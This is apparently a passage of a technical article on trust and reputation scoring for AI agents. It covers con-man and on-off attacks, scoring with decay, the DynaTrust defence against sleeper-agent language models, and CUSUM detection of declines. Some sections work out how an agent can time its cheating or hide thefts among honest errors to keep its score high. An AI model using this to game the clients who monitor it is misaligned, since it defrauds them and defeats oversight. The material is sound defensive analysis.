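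An agent whose score has collapsed can return under a new name, a practice known as whitewashing. Such (2013), in *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, notes that a low reputation gives an agent good reason to do this. Hoffman and colleagues add that whitewashing works best where newcomers start with the same score as participants with a long good history. They also describe a group version, the oscillation attack, in which one team cheats while another behaves well and slows the fall of the cheats' scores. The teams swap roles when the cheating team's reputation is used up. TrustGuard is among the systems built to resist this attack.

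### How many good acts pay for a bad one

A con-man agent that keeps the same name has to regain trust each time it cheats. In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, Salehi-Abari and White worked out how many good acts this takes under five scoring models. Their con-man behaves well until its score reaches a level T, cheats once, then rebuilds its score to T before cheating again. If the number of good acts needed per cycle never exceeds some fixed limit, the con-man can continue indefinitely.

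The proof is shortest for the beta formula, and the full version is in *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*. Let N be the number of past interactions, including the formula's two imaginary ones. At a score of T, the agent has TN successes. It cheats once, which adds 1 to the total, and then succeeds g times. The score is back at T when

(TN + g) / (N + 1 + g) = T

and therefore

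g = T / (1 − T)

The number of past interactions, N, cancels out, so at a threshold of 0.9 the agent needs nine good acts to make up for each bad one, whether it is new or has worked for ten years. A longer record only makes the drop in its score smaller. One failure lowers a score of 90 per cent to 89.1 per cent after 100 past interactions, and to 89.991 per cent after 10,000.

Regret, by Sabater and Sierra, weights each rating by its position in the sequence, so the tenth rating counts ten times as much as the first. In Yu and Singh's model, each good act closes a fraction a of the gap between the score and its maximum of 1. Each bad act divides the gap by 1 − b, which widens it. Both models, like FIRE, use a scale from −1 to +1, on which 0.8 corresponds to 90 per cent good behaviour.

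| Model | Good acts needed for each bad one | What the con-man must know |
|---|---|---|
| Beta and similar models | T/(1 − T), so 9 at T = 0.9 | Only the score it wants to keep |
| Regret | Fewer than (1 + T)/(1 − T), so under 9 at T = 0.8 | Only the score it wants to keep |
| FIRE | From 4.4 (λ = 4) to 7.8 (λ = 32) at T = 0.8 | λ, which controls how fast old ratings lose weight |
| Yu and Singh | ln(1 − b)/ln(1 − a), so 7 with a = 0.05 and b = 0.3 | a and b |

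Salehi-Abari and White rate the risk as high for the beta models and Regret, because an agent can exploit them without knowing their settings, and as medium for FIRE and for Yu and Singh's model, which an agent can exploit at any setting once it knows that setting. In FIRE, however, the number of good acts needed between thefts rises with λ but never exceeds nine at this threshold, so an agent that doesn't know λ can still exploit the model by behaving well nine times before each theft.

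The FIRE results also show that forgetting quickly lets an agent cheat more often, even though each betrayal lowers its score more. With λ = 4, a single betrayal drops the score from 0.8 to 0.4, but five good acts restore it. With λ = 32, the score falls only to about 0.74 but takes eight good acts to recover.

Heavier penalties don't always prevent this kind of exploitation either. In an earlier simulation of 400 interactions, Salehi-Abari and White set the penalty for cheating in Yu and Singh's model (b) to ten times the reward for cooperating (a). An agent that cheated once after every 20 good acts still ended up trusted.

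A score of 90 per cent is in one sense accurate for an agent that follows every nine good acts with one bad act. A client who accepts that score has accepted a 10 per cent failure rate, but has not agreed to let the agent choose which acts will be bad.

### AER, a scheme that remembers betrayals

Salehi-Abari and White illustrate their remedy with a miller, Bob, who supplies flour to two bakers, Carol and Alice. Carol orders 50 kg a day and doubles her order after ten good deliveries. When Bob then sends bad flour, she goes back to 50 kg, and he repeats the trick indefinitely. Alice cuts her order to 40 kg after the first bad delivery and requires twice as many good deliveries before raising it. She cuts it further each time he sends bad flour, and cancels the contract after five rounds.

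Their scheme, AER, builds Alice's habits into Yu and Singh's model. Each betrayal changes both settings:

new a = a × (1 − b)

new b = b + γ × (1 − b)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. After each betrayal, trust grows more slowly and the next betrayal reduces it by more. If a starts at 0.05, b at 0.3, and γ is 0.1, the con-man needs 13 good acts to recover from its first betrayal, then 26, 54, 122 and 302 for the next four. Under the original model it would need seven every time. Salehi-Abari and White prove that the number of good acts needed always rises, so a con-man that repeats a fixed cycle eventually fails to recover the trust it loses.

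The rule treats every failure as a betrayal, so it penalises honest mistakes heavily. An invoice agent with a 2 per cent error rate completes an average of 49 invoices between mistakes. From its third mistake on, it would typically make another before it had recovered from the last, and its chance of completing 302 invoices without an error is about 0.2 per cent. The version published in 2009 is milder because good conduct gradually restores a to its starting value, but the proof omits this recovery. The guarantee therefore applies to the version without recovery, which would eventually condemn almost any agent that makes mistakes.

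AER also relies on one client's own observations. If it were applied to shared feedback, competitors could abuse it, because five false complaints would do as much damage as five real betrayals. Hoffman and colleagues describe the general trade-off. Making a score react strongly to bad reports punishes misconduct quickly, but it also makes the score easier to ruin with false reports.

### When cheating pays more than honesty

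The points above do not explain why an agent would want to destroy a valuable record. *Tempting the Agent* describes an agent's standing with two numbers between 0 and 1. The reputation level measures how good the agent's ratings are, and the maturity measures how much evidence supports them. Together they determine v, the volume of business clients entrust to the agent. In the paper's simulations, v is the square root of the product of level and maturity. At a level of 0.98, an agent with a maturity of 0.64 therefore gets four times as much business as one with a maturity of 0.04.

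In each period the agent chooses between two payoffs:

honesty = f × v − effort − cost of the stake + δ × value of the updated record

cheating = (θ − k) × v − R + δ × value of starting again

An honest agent earns a fee, f, on its volume. A cheat takes a share θ of that volume, loses its stake k if the market requires one, and pays R to re-establish itself. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar earned next period.

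The simulations use a fee of 6 per cent and let a cheat take 70 per cent. Suppose a fully trusted agent handles $1,000 a period, a new identity handles $10, and restarting costs $50. For simplicity, assume that honest effort costs nothing and that standing changes so slowly that an honest agent's business stays constant. With δ at 0.9 and no stake, permanent honesty is worth $60/(1 − 0.9), or $600. Cheating once brings $700, less $50 to restart, plus about $5 from the new identity's future business. That comes to about $655, which is more than honesty is worth, so the agent cheats.

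An agent that handles only $400 a period would make $240 from honesty and about $235 from cheating, so it stays honest. The two earn the same at about $446, and above that cheating earns more. An agent whose business slowly grew past that point would have behaved well at every earlier step, and its record would not show that it was about to cheat.

Without a stake, more business increases the temptation to steal in this simplified case only when θ(1 − δ) is greater than f, that is, when the sum an agent can steal exceeds the present value of the fees it gives up. If δ were 0.95, the fully trusted agent's honest income would be worth $1,200, far more than it could steal. Anything that makes an operator care less about next year, such as a plan to close down, lowers δ and makes stealing more attractive.

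### What a stake does

A stake is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. Suppose the market requires a stake of 10 per cent of the agent's volume, and tying up the money costs the agent 3 per cent of the stake per period. The fully trusted agent would now make about $555 from cheating, after losing its $100 stake. If it stays honest, its net income falls from $60 to $57 a period, so honesty is worth $570, slightly more than cheating.

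The stake lowers the payoff from both honesty and cheating, and it deters cheating here because it lowers the payoff from cheating more. If tying up a dollar for one period costs more than 1 − δ, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. In the simplified case, this effect is never strong enough to make an honest agent cheat, as long as the cost rate stays below the fee rate. *Tempting the Agent* leaves open what happens with larger costs, and suggests paying interest on stakes to keep the costs down.

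A stake can also reduce the quality of honest work. In the model, the most profitable level of effort for an agent that never cheats stays the same or falls as the stake grows. The same is true as its reputation level rises, because an agent with near-perfect ratings gains little from improving them. As maturity increases, the most profitable level of effort stays the same or rises. A high score can thus lead an agent to do slightly worse work even if it has no plan to defraud anyone.

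An agent that must start again under a new identity after a betrayal loses both its level and its maturity. If it can keep its name, it keeps its long record. Where each result changes the score by only 1 per cent of the gap, a betrayal lowers a level of 0.98 only to 0.97, so the slow updating that hides a decline also softens the punishment for it. In the simulations, cheating generally benefited agents in more situations when they could keep their identity.

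These results come from a model that uses no market data. The model favours the reputation system by assuming that feedback follows predictably from quality and that nobody posts false reviews.

### Why some reputations cannot last

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) reached a more general conclusion about reputations for behaviour that a seller would rather avoid. In its model, one long-lived seller deals with a series of buyers. The buyers think the seller may be a committed type that always makes a high effort, or a normal type that makes an effort only when that is profitable. They see results, which depend partly on luck.

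If the seller is in fact normal, the buyers will almost certainly find out in the long run. In every equilibrium of the game, the probability they give to the committed type shrinks towards zero. The theorem requires several conditions:

- Any result can follow from any level of effort, so no single result proves anything.
- With enough results, buyers can tell high effort from low.
- The seller would gain by making less effort if buyers were certain of high effort.
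- Buyers have one best response to a seller that always makes a high effort.
- The seller's type never changes.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the buyers never ruled out the committed type. With unlimited evidence, that could only happen if the normal seller's results looked like the committed seller's, so the buyers would come to expect high effort from either type. They would then put one more bad result down to luck and hardly change their beliefs. The normal seller would realise this and start to make less effort. But if it kept doing so, the buyers would eventually identify it from its results, which contradicts the assumption that they stayed uncertain.

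This result implies that a long record doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the buyers' confidence gives the seller an incentive to slack. It doesn't establish when this will happen, however, and a patient seller may profit from its reputation for a very long time first. The last condition also fails for many AI agents, because their operators keep replacing the model. If buyers know that the seller may have changed, old evidence never settles what kind of seller it is now, so a good seller has a continuing reason to prove itself.

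### eBay sellers after a complaint and before an exit

Evidence from real sellers partly fits this picture. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) uses the feedback histories of a panel of eBay sellers. A seller's sales grew by about 5 per cent a week before its first negative rating and shrank by about 8 per cent a week afterwards. Buyers evidently read the record, so sellers stood to lose sales by damaging it.

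After the first negative rating, further ones arrived about 25 per cent faster and had much less effect on sales. This is consistent with sellers trying hard to protect a spotless record and making less effort once it is gone. The same pattern could also arise with no change in the service if buyers find it easier to complain about a seller once someone else has.

Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave the market, and just before they left they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. Some were probably exploiting a reputation they would soon no longer need. Others may have been running out of money, stock or interest and left because their business was already failing, and ratings alone can't distinguish the two groups.

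### Telling a plan from an accident

Salehi-Abari and White imagine an eBay seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month and keeps a high rating. An honest seller with a 2 per cent defect rate would have the same score, so their records could differ only in which orders failed and when.

The size of the faulty orders is the most useful clue to whether a seller is exploiting its record. If 5 per cent of a seller's orders are large and faults occur at random, about one in 20 faulty orders should be large. The chance that 12 or more of the 20 would be large is about one in 50 billion. Such a result is very unlikely to be chance, but the seller may still be innocent, because large jobs are often harder. Comparing the seller with others that handle large orders would help, if there are enough of them.

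The timing of failures is a second clue. A con-man that follows the simplest plan cheats after every nine good acts. An agent that fails at random one time in ten is much less regular. Ten per cent of its failures come immediately after another failure, and 13.5 per cent come after at least 19 successes in a row. An attacker can hide its regularity by varying the gaps between cheats, though this takes a few extra good acts.

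Another clue is how an agent behaves when its score nears the threshold. An agent that improves when its score falls to 90 per cent, and gets worse again once it is safe, seems to be responding to the score, since foreign tax codes are equally hard to read whatever the score is. But the operator might be responding instead. Many operators probably neglect an agent while its ratings are good and repair it when clients start to leave, which would produce the same rise and fall in its record as an on-off attack.

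In some cases, it is impossible to tell from the data whether harm was deliberate. An operator that moves its agent to a cheaper model after earning a good record produces the same data whether it meant to defraud clients or believed the new model was just as good. A single large loss after years of good work could be a theft or a mistake. An attacker can also hide thefts among honest errors. If an agent normally fails 20 tasks in 1,000 and adds ten thefts, chosen without regard to size or timing, its total of 30 failures is only a little over two standard deviations above normal.

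The cause of a decline often makes little difference when predicting the failure rate on the next task. It matters more when a client decides how to respond, because deterrents such as larger stakes do little about an honest decline. A client could learn about the cause by announcing that it will check every result for a month. If the failures stop at once, someone was able to prevent them all along, but may have been careless rather than dishonest.

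## Giving recent behaviour more weight

A score will show a decline sooner if old reports count for less, whether the decline comes from fraud or neglect. The two usual methods are a sliding window and exponential decay. Both make the score follow the agent's behaviour more closely but base it on less evidence.

### Windows and decay

A sliding window averages only the latest W reports, or only those from a recent period, such as the six months eBay used. The score can also change because an old report drops out. With a window of 50, if the oldest report is a failure, the agent's next success raises its score by two percentage points.

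Exponential decay is smoother. Whenever a new report arrives, the weight of every older one is multiplied by the decay factor r, a number between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the exponentially weighted average, the rule is

new score = r × old score + (1 − r) × new report

where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. At r = 0.9, a report loses half its weight after about seven newer ones. At r = 0.99, this takes 69.

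ElSalamouny and colleagues apply decay to the beta formula by shrinking the counts of successes and failures before adding each new result. In their example, r is 0.5 and an agent succeeds five times. Its successes add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 1.94, which gives a score of 2.94/3.94, or 0.75, compared with 0.86 without decay. The agent then fails once. The successes shrink to 0.97, the failure counts as 1, and the score drops to 1.97/3.97, or just under 0.5.

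A single failure has thus returned the agent to the score of an agent with no history. This is sensible if agents' behaviour often worsens suddenly, but far too harsh if the failure was an accident.

### A ceiling on certainty

Under decay, the total weight of a record can never exceed

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

That is two reports at r = 0.5, ten at r = 0.9 and a hundred at r = 0.99, however long the agent has worked. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that decay can make strong certainty impossible. (Their text compares r = 0.9 to eight observations, but their own formula gives ten.)

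The ceiling also limits the beta score itself, because the two imaginary reports in the formula never fade. At r = 0.9, a flawless agent can't score more than 11/12, or 91.7 per cent. An agent that succeeds 98 per cent of the time has an average score of exactly 90 per cent, and scores below that more than a quarter of the time. A client who adds decay to the beta formula must therefore lower the threshold, or drop the imaginary reports once the agent has some history.

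### Decay and hidden states

To find out when decay helps, ElSalamouny and colleagues compare it with a hidden Markov model. In this model, the agent is always in one of several states, each with its own success rate. After every interaction, it stays in its state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. The states are "hidden" because a client sees only successes and failures. A client who knew all the probabilities could still work out, after each result, how likely each state was and how likely the next interaction was to succeed.

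Consider again their agent with two states, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time in its good state and 5 per cent in its bad one, and leaves the bad state much sooner. The three methods give these chances that the next task will succeed:

| Record so far | Beta formula | Beta with r = 0.5 | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five successes | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Five successes, one failure | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
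| Five successes, two failures | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The first failure changes the hidden Markov model's estimate only slightly, because an agent in the good state still fails one task in 20. The second changes it much more, because two failures in a row are much more likely in the bad state. Decay can't distinguish an isolated failure from a second in a row. To use the model, however, a client would have to estimate its probabilities from a record long enough to include several changes of state.

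The paper measures the error of a decayed beta score as the average squared gap between the score and the agent's true chance of success on the next task. It derives a formula for this error after a very long history, then applies it to an agent with four states, with success rates of 100, 70, 30 and 0 per cent. The agent stays in its state with a fixed probability and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random.

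If the agent stays in the same state less than half the time, the error is smallest when r is close to 1, which means almost no decay. The latest results describe a state that the agent has probably left, so its long-run average is a better guide. An agent that never changes state also needs no decay, because all its results describe the same behaviour.

Decay helps with agents between these extremes. For an agent with a 99 per cent chance of staying, the formula has a typical error (the square root of the average squared gap) of 38 percentage points without decay. The best setting, r = 0.87, cuts this to 14 points, while r = 0.99 leaves it at 28 and r = 0.5 at 21. If the chance of staying rises to 99.9 per cent, the best r rises to about 0.95. The paper concludes that decay makes sense only for relatively stable agents, and that the result depends heavily on the choice of r.

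These agents jump between a few fixed levels, much like an agent whose provider occasionally swaps the model. The formula also assumes the agent keeps returning to every state. An agent that slowly gets worse and never recovers breaks that assumption, so it needs a separate calculation.

### Lag against noise

Take the agent whose success rate falls from 98 to 78 per cent by 0.1 points a task, and score it with an exponentially weighted average that starts at 98 per cent. Let d be the fall per task and L the expected gap between the score and the true rate. Each task widens the gap to L + d, and the new report then closes a share 1 − r of it, which leaves r(L + d). The gap stops growing when

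L = r(L + d)

L = d × r/(1 − r)

The score therefore eventually matches the level the agent had r/(1 − r) tasks earlier. At r = 0.9 the lag is 9 tasks, which puts the score 0.9 points away from the agent's current level. At r = 0.99 the lag is 99 tasks and the gap is 9.9 points.

The true rate reaches 90 per cent after 80 tasks. The expected score reaches it after about 89 tasks at r = 0.9 and about 159 at r = 0.99. The second figure is less than 80 + 99 because the gap between the true rate and the expected score is still growing when the score reaches 90 per cent.

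A smaller r also makes the score jumpier. For an agent with a steady success rate p, the standard deviation of the score is

√(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − r)/(1 + r))

A sliding window of (1 + r)/(1 − r) reports has exactly the same spread and lasting lag, so with either method, reducing one increases the other.

| Scoring rule | Window with the same lag and spread | Tasks until the score is below 90% | Expected failures in that time | Most that one failure can cost | Spread for a steady 98% agent |
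|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 19 reports | 89 | 6 | 10 points | 3.2 points |
| r = 0.99 | 199 reports | 159 | 16 | 1 point | 1.0 point |
| r = 0.999 | 1,999 reports | 612 | 115 | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Plain average after 1,000 tasks | – | 833 | 163 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |

At r = 0.9, one failure lowers a healthy agent's score from 98 per cent to 88.2 per cent. Two successes would bring it back above 90 per cent, but if clients reject every agent below that threshold, it gets no work, so no new reports arrive and its score can't recover. An agent that fails 2 per cent of its tasks has an 87 per cent chance of at least one failure in its next 100, so this rule would soon exclude almost every good agent.

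At r = 0.99, the threshold is eight standard deviations below a healthy agent's average, so a false rejection is very unlikely, but about ten more failures occur before clients notice the decline. For this threshold and this rate of decline, r = 0.99 is clearly the better choice. It would not be with a threshold of 97 per cent, because ordinary bad luck would often push a healthy agent below the threshold.

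### Falling faster than rising

A client could also treat good and bad behaviour differently. In *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks*, Salimitari, Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that ordinary averages handle on-off attacks badly because they either react too slowly to misconduct or let trust recover too quickly afterwards. They propose an average with unequal weights.

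Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard*, borrowed a design from control engineering, where a controller responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change. Their score for each time interval has three matching terms:

score = α × R + β × H + γ × (R − H)

R is the average rating in the current interval, H is a weighted average over earlier intervals, and R − H measures the change. The weight γ is small when the agent is improving and larger when it is getting worse.

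If α and β add up to 1, the formula simplifies to H + (α + γ)(R − H), so α + γ is the share of any change that is reflected in the score at once. In one set of simulations, α was 0.2, β was 0.8, and γ was 0.05 for rises and 0.2 for falls. With these values, if an agent drops from a history of 98 per cent to a current 78 per cent, its score falls by 40 per cent of the difference, to 90. If it climbs from 78 to 98, its score rises by 25 per cent of the difference, to 83.

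The paper's stated design calls for a γ larger than β when an agent gets worse, but these simulations used a γ of 0.2 and a β of 0.8. A harsher γ of 0.9, consistent with that design, would have cut the score to 76, below the agent's actual performance.

Srivatsa and colleagues measured an attacker's net loss from misbehaving as the average gap over time between its actual behaviour and its score. Good work that hasn't yet raised the score adds to the loss, and trust that the attacker abuses reduces it. With a simple score that ignores history, the loss was close to zero. When attackers switched between good and bad behaviour every 10 time units, histories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals produced losses in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. A history longer than the attacker's cycle was much more effective because the score still reflected the last bad spell when the next one began.

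The researchers also tested less regular attackers. The attackers' relative cost was 2.28 for random switching, 2.08 for random levels of behaviour and 1.36 for a smooth wave, compared with 1 for regular switching. Gradual change therefore benefited attackers less than regular, sudden switching. But behaviour in the wave improved again after each decline, so the test provides little evidence about an agent that declines and stays bad.

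The long history works best against on-off attacks, but it is the slowest to show a steady decline. Suppose that agent's success rate falls by 2 points per interval and H gives earlier intervals equal weight. With the settings above and a history of 5 intervals, the score stays about 3.6 points too high. With the settings used for 15 intervals (0.1, 0.9, and 0.2 for falls), it stays about 11 points too high.

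### Unequal updates in DynaTrust

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses unequal updates to protect teams of language-model agents from "sleeper agents", which behave well until a trigger sets off malicious behaviour. A small language model first screens every instruction that one agent sends to another. If an instruction looks doubtful or harmful, the system forms a jury of other agents with relevant expertise and good trust scores. It weights each vote by the juror's trust score multiplied by the juror's stated confidence.

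The verdict then updates the sender's beta distribution. A safe instruction adds ω, which is larger for more critical tasks, to the count of good results. An unsafe one adds ω × Ψ to the count of bad results, where Ψ is a penalty factor much greater than 1. The trust score is the good count divided by the total. If the score falls below 0.3, the system cuts the agent off and starts a replacement with the same role, an empty memory and a clean trust record.

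Li and colleagues ran their tests on four frameworks for agent teams, each with five language models, and made some of the coding agents attackers. They mixed ordinary programming tasks with malicious triggers at a ratio of five to one.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolate an agent at its first violation | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
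| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction separately, blocked 48.7 per cent of attacks. The trust scores contributed to DynaTrust's result. Without them, the system blocked about 80 per cent of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 6.6 per cent of ordinary tasks. Tolerating occasional violations also avoided most of the damage that immediate isolation did to ordinary work.

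In a longer run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the attacker's trust score dropped after attacks and partly recovered between them. It first fell below 0.3 at turn 69. The jury could block harmful instructions in the meantime, but a client relying only on the score would have lacked that protection.

DynaTrust has no decay, so it still reacts more slowly to agents with long records. The paper doesn't give the value of Ψ, but if it is 20 and ω stays constant, the score of an agent with 100 safe results and no unsafe ones falls below 0.3 only after 12 unsafe results. With 1,000 safe results, it takes 117. The penalty multiplies the effect of each failure, but the number of failures clients experience before the score falls that low still grows in proportion to the record.

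The penalty also lowers the scores of honest agents. With Ψ at 20, an agent that sends an unsafe instruction by mistake 2 per cent of the time settles at a score of 0.71, and one that does so 11 per cent of the time is eventually replaced. Replacing an agent with a clean copy helps if an attacker corrupted the old agent's memory, but if the fault lies in the model, the copy has the same fault and starts with full trust.

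### How much history to keep

ElSalamouny and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that sets the decay factor r to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of interactions over which behaviour stays constant. If an operator updates its agent every 200 tasks, r would be 0.995. They point out that the rule comes with no method for estimating m, and a client usually can't see when an operator makes changes.

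The length of the window also affects how well a score deters cheating. Suppose an agent's income is proportional to its score. With a window of W reports, one failure lowers the score by 1/W for the next W tasks. The total loss equals the pay for one task whatever W is, but a longer window spreads it over more tasks. If the agent values income 1 per cent less for each task it has to wait, the loss is worth 95 per cent of a task's pay with a window of 10, but only 10 per cent with a window of 1,000. Short windows therefore deter impatient agents better in this simple case. If clients instead require a minimum score, the effect depends on how close the agent is to that minimum.

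Srivatsa and colleagues cite a result by Dellarocas that storing only the latest interval's feedback is enough. That result assumes error-free feedback and rational participants. But when some feedback was wrong or dishonest in Srivatsa and colleagues' own simulations, a longer history kept scores steadier.

A window can cover a fixed time or a fixed number of reports, and each choice causes problems for agents with little work. An invoice agent with five jobs a month would have five reports in a 30-day window. Even if its success rate had fallen to 78 per cent, all five would be positive 29 per cent of the time. A window of 199 reports would reach back more than three years. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (Ziauddin, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) considers the same problem for devices that rate online services, and proposes adjusting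 the window until it contains enough transactions. This gives a steadier score, but for a rarely used agent the extra reports are the oldest ones.

*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* avoids a fixed setting altogether. It treats an agent's past record as if it were a witness whose testimony the client can check. After each batch of tasks, the client compares the success rate in the record with the latest results and calculates

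accuracy = 1 − √((p − m)² + v)

where p is the success rate in the record, and m and v are the mean and variance of the beta distribution for the new batch. The client combines these accuracies into a "trust in history", which determines how much weight the old evidence keeps. A record that predicts well keeps most of its weight, and one that predicts badly fades sooner.

For a record of 98 per cent, a batch with 49 successes in 50 gives an accuracy of 0.97, and a batch with 39 gives 0.78. An abrupt change therefore reduces trust in the record. But the algorithm adds up the accuracies without discounting older ones, so this trust is itself a cumulative score. After 20 batches at 0.97, a single batch at 0.78 lowers it only to about 0.96. The algorithm reacts even less to gradual drift, because each batch is much like the ones before it.

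In simulations, the adaptive method matched or beat fixed settings for an agent that occasionally behaved badly for a while. A fixed setting that strongly discounted the past did better for agents that turned bad halfway through or whose quality drifted in small steps. The paper also tested the method on the ratings of five Amazon sellers, who had between 60 and 452 ratings each. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error in predicting the next rating was 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the best fixed decay factor, 0.82, which the researchers could identify only after seeing the data. Both errors are equivalent to about 1.4 stars out of five. Because the gain is small and the sample tiny, the method's main advantage is that nobody has to choose a setting in advance.

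### What forgetting costs

Old misconduct loses weight along with old successes. At r = 0.99, a theft that happened 500 tasks ago carries less than 1 per cent of the weight of a new report. In one of the TrustGuard simulations, an agent that had behaved badly for 100 time units regained its standing within 10, because the history covered only 10 intervals. To cover a longer history without storing every interval, TrustGuard stores older intervals as averages over spans that double in length (one interval, then two, then four). Eight stored numbers cover about 256 intervals, and the system discards anything older.

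Giving old reports less weight makes rare harms especially hard to detect. At r = 0.99, the whole record never carries more weight than 100 new reports, and 100 flawless tasks can rule out only a failure rate above about 3 per cent. A client who cares about one forged account number in 10,000 invoices needs the full history. Keeping a permanent list of serious failures alongside the decayed score would solve part of this problem.

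Agents that work only occasionally can lose their standing without doing anything wrong. Suppose reports lose half their weight every 30 days, and an agent with 980 successes in 1,000 tasks then does no work for a year. Its beta score falls to 55 per cent, close to a newcomer's. Some loss of confidence is reasonable, since the operator may have changed the agent in the meantime, but an idle agent can end up with the same score as one that clients have found mediocre.

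Giving recent behaviour more weight also makes honest errors count for more. Ziauddin and colleagues warn that emphasising recent ratings can make a good provider look malicious after a few technical faults, and a malicious one look good after a few honest transactions. False reports count for more too. If an agent's score is a plain average over 1,000 tasks, its operator would need 1,200 fake positive reports to raise it from 78 to 90 per cent. With a decay factor of r = 0.99, the operator would need 79, and with r = 0.9 only eight.

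Even with honest feedback, a slow enough decline still goes undetected. The drifting invoice agent's error rate, for example, starts at 2 per cent and rises by a fifth of a percentage point with every hundred invoices. At r = 0.99, its score is only about 0.2 points too high, well within the random spread. But the score takes about 4,100 tasks to fall below 90 per cent, and by then the agent has failed about 250 tasks, three times as many as an unchanged agent would. A client who sees a score of 93 per cent during this decline can't tell whether the agent has always worked at that level or used to be much better, because the reports from its best period no longer carry any weight.

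## Comparing an agent with its own baseline

A baseline is a stored description of how an agent worked in an earlier period. It lets a client check whether the agent still behaves as it did, rather than judge how good its record is. Without baselines, the client can't tell an agent that has always succeeded 93 per cent of the time from one that has fallen to 93 per cent from 98.

Comparing an agent with its own baseline doesn't replace client ratings, because a consistently careless agent matches its baseline. But a baseline can cover conduct that clients never rate, such as which files an invoice agent opens.

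### From features to an alarm

Someone first has to choose which features to watch. For the invoice agent, these might be its failure rate, the share of invoices it holds, the number of tool calls per invoice and the types of records it looks up. An operator can log all of them, but an outside client usually sees only the agent's answers.

The next step is to choose a reference period, such as the first 1,000 invoices after the client has thoroughly checked the agent's work. Suppose 50 per cent of the agent's lookups in this period were of purchase orders, 45 per cent of bank records and 5 per cent of tax tables. This month the shares are 48, 36 and 5 per cent, and the other 11 per cent of lookups are of payroll files.

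The client then needs a measure of distance. One simple choice is half the sum of the absolute differences:

(2 + 9 + 0 + 11) / 2 = 11

So 11 per cent of the lookups have moved from one category to another.

Finally, the client decides how large a distance should raise an alarm. It can compare weeks within the reference period to see how much they differ by chance, then set the alarm level somewhat above that. A higher level causes fewer false alarms but delays detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring language models as the same trade-off, which statisticians have studied for decades as change-point detection.

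Comparing an agent with its own baseline takes more reports than scoring it, because the client needs enough from both the earlier period and the recent one. Most rated agents on ERC-8004 have too few reports for either.

### CUSUM

The best-known change detector is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). Suppose the invoice agent normally fails 2 per cent of its tasks, and a client wants to know if that rises to 10 per cent. After each task, the client asks how much more likely the result would be at the higher rate. A failure is five times as likely. A success is slightly less likely, by a factor of 0.90/0.98. Taking logarithms turns these factors into points that can be added up:

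failure: ln(0.10/0.02) = +1.61

success: ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085

new total = old total + points for the latest result, or 0 if that is negative

The client raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level, say 5. Three failures in a row give 4.83 points, which isn't enough. Four failures trigger the alarm if no more than 16 successes come between them.

CUSUM's total can't go below zero, so good results don't accumulate to offset later bad ones, as they do in a cumulative score such as a plain average. An agent with 10,000 good results therefore starts its decline with no more protection than an agent with 100.

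In the earlier example, the agent's failure rate rises from 2 per cent by 0.1 percentage points a task. When the failure rate is p, the total is expected to change by 1.69p − 0.085 per task, which is positive only if p is above 5 per cent. The failure rate reaches that level after 30 tasks. After n more tasks, the expected total is about 0.00085n², which reaches 5 when n is 77. The alarm therefore comes about 107 tasks after the decline begins, when the agent has failed about 8 tasks. Chance can shift this by a few dozen tasks either way. With 1,000 earlier tasks, the plain average took 833 tasks and 163 failures to fall below 90 per cent.

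The alarm level h also guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms. Each time the total leaves zero, the chance that an unchanged agent takes it to h before it returns to zero is at most e⁻ʰ. A false alarm therefore takes at least eʰ departures from zero on average, and each departure lasts at least one task. At level 5, false alarms are at least e⁵, or about 148, tasks apart on average. For an agent that steadily fails 2 per cent of the time, the true average is much higher, at about 5,000 tasks. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 tasks, the client has to raise the level to 9.2, and the alarm for the declining agent then comes after about 134 tasks instead of 107.

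These figures depend on the client having the right baseline. If the agent's normal failure rate is really 5 per cent, a detector that assumes 2 per cent will raise an alarm about every 220 tasks even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The detector is also designed to catch a failure rate of 10 per cent. If the agent's failures doubled to 4 per cent and stayed there, the total would still tend back towards zero, and only an unlucky cluster of failures would trigger an alarm. A client who cares about such a rise should run a second detector designed for it.

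CUSUM also detects the much slower decline of the invoice agent whose error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points per hundred invoices. The expected total reaches 5 after about 2,050 invoices, and chance clusters of errors would usually trigger the alarm earlier. The score with a decay factor of 0.99 took about 4,100 invoices to fall below 90 per cent.

An agent's text and tool calls are harder to track than its failures, which can simply be counted. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classic procedures often need a known or simple description of the data before the change, which is impractical for the output of generative AI. It proposes a program that places imaginary bets on how the data may have shifted and learns from earlier observations how to bet. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) keeps CUSUM,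 but fits a model to healthy runs of the agent and adds up how unexpected each new step is on several channels.

### ADWIN and reputation epochs

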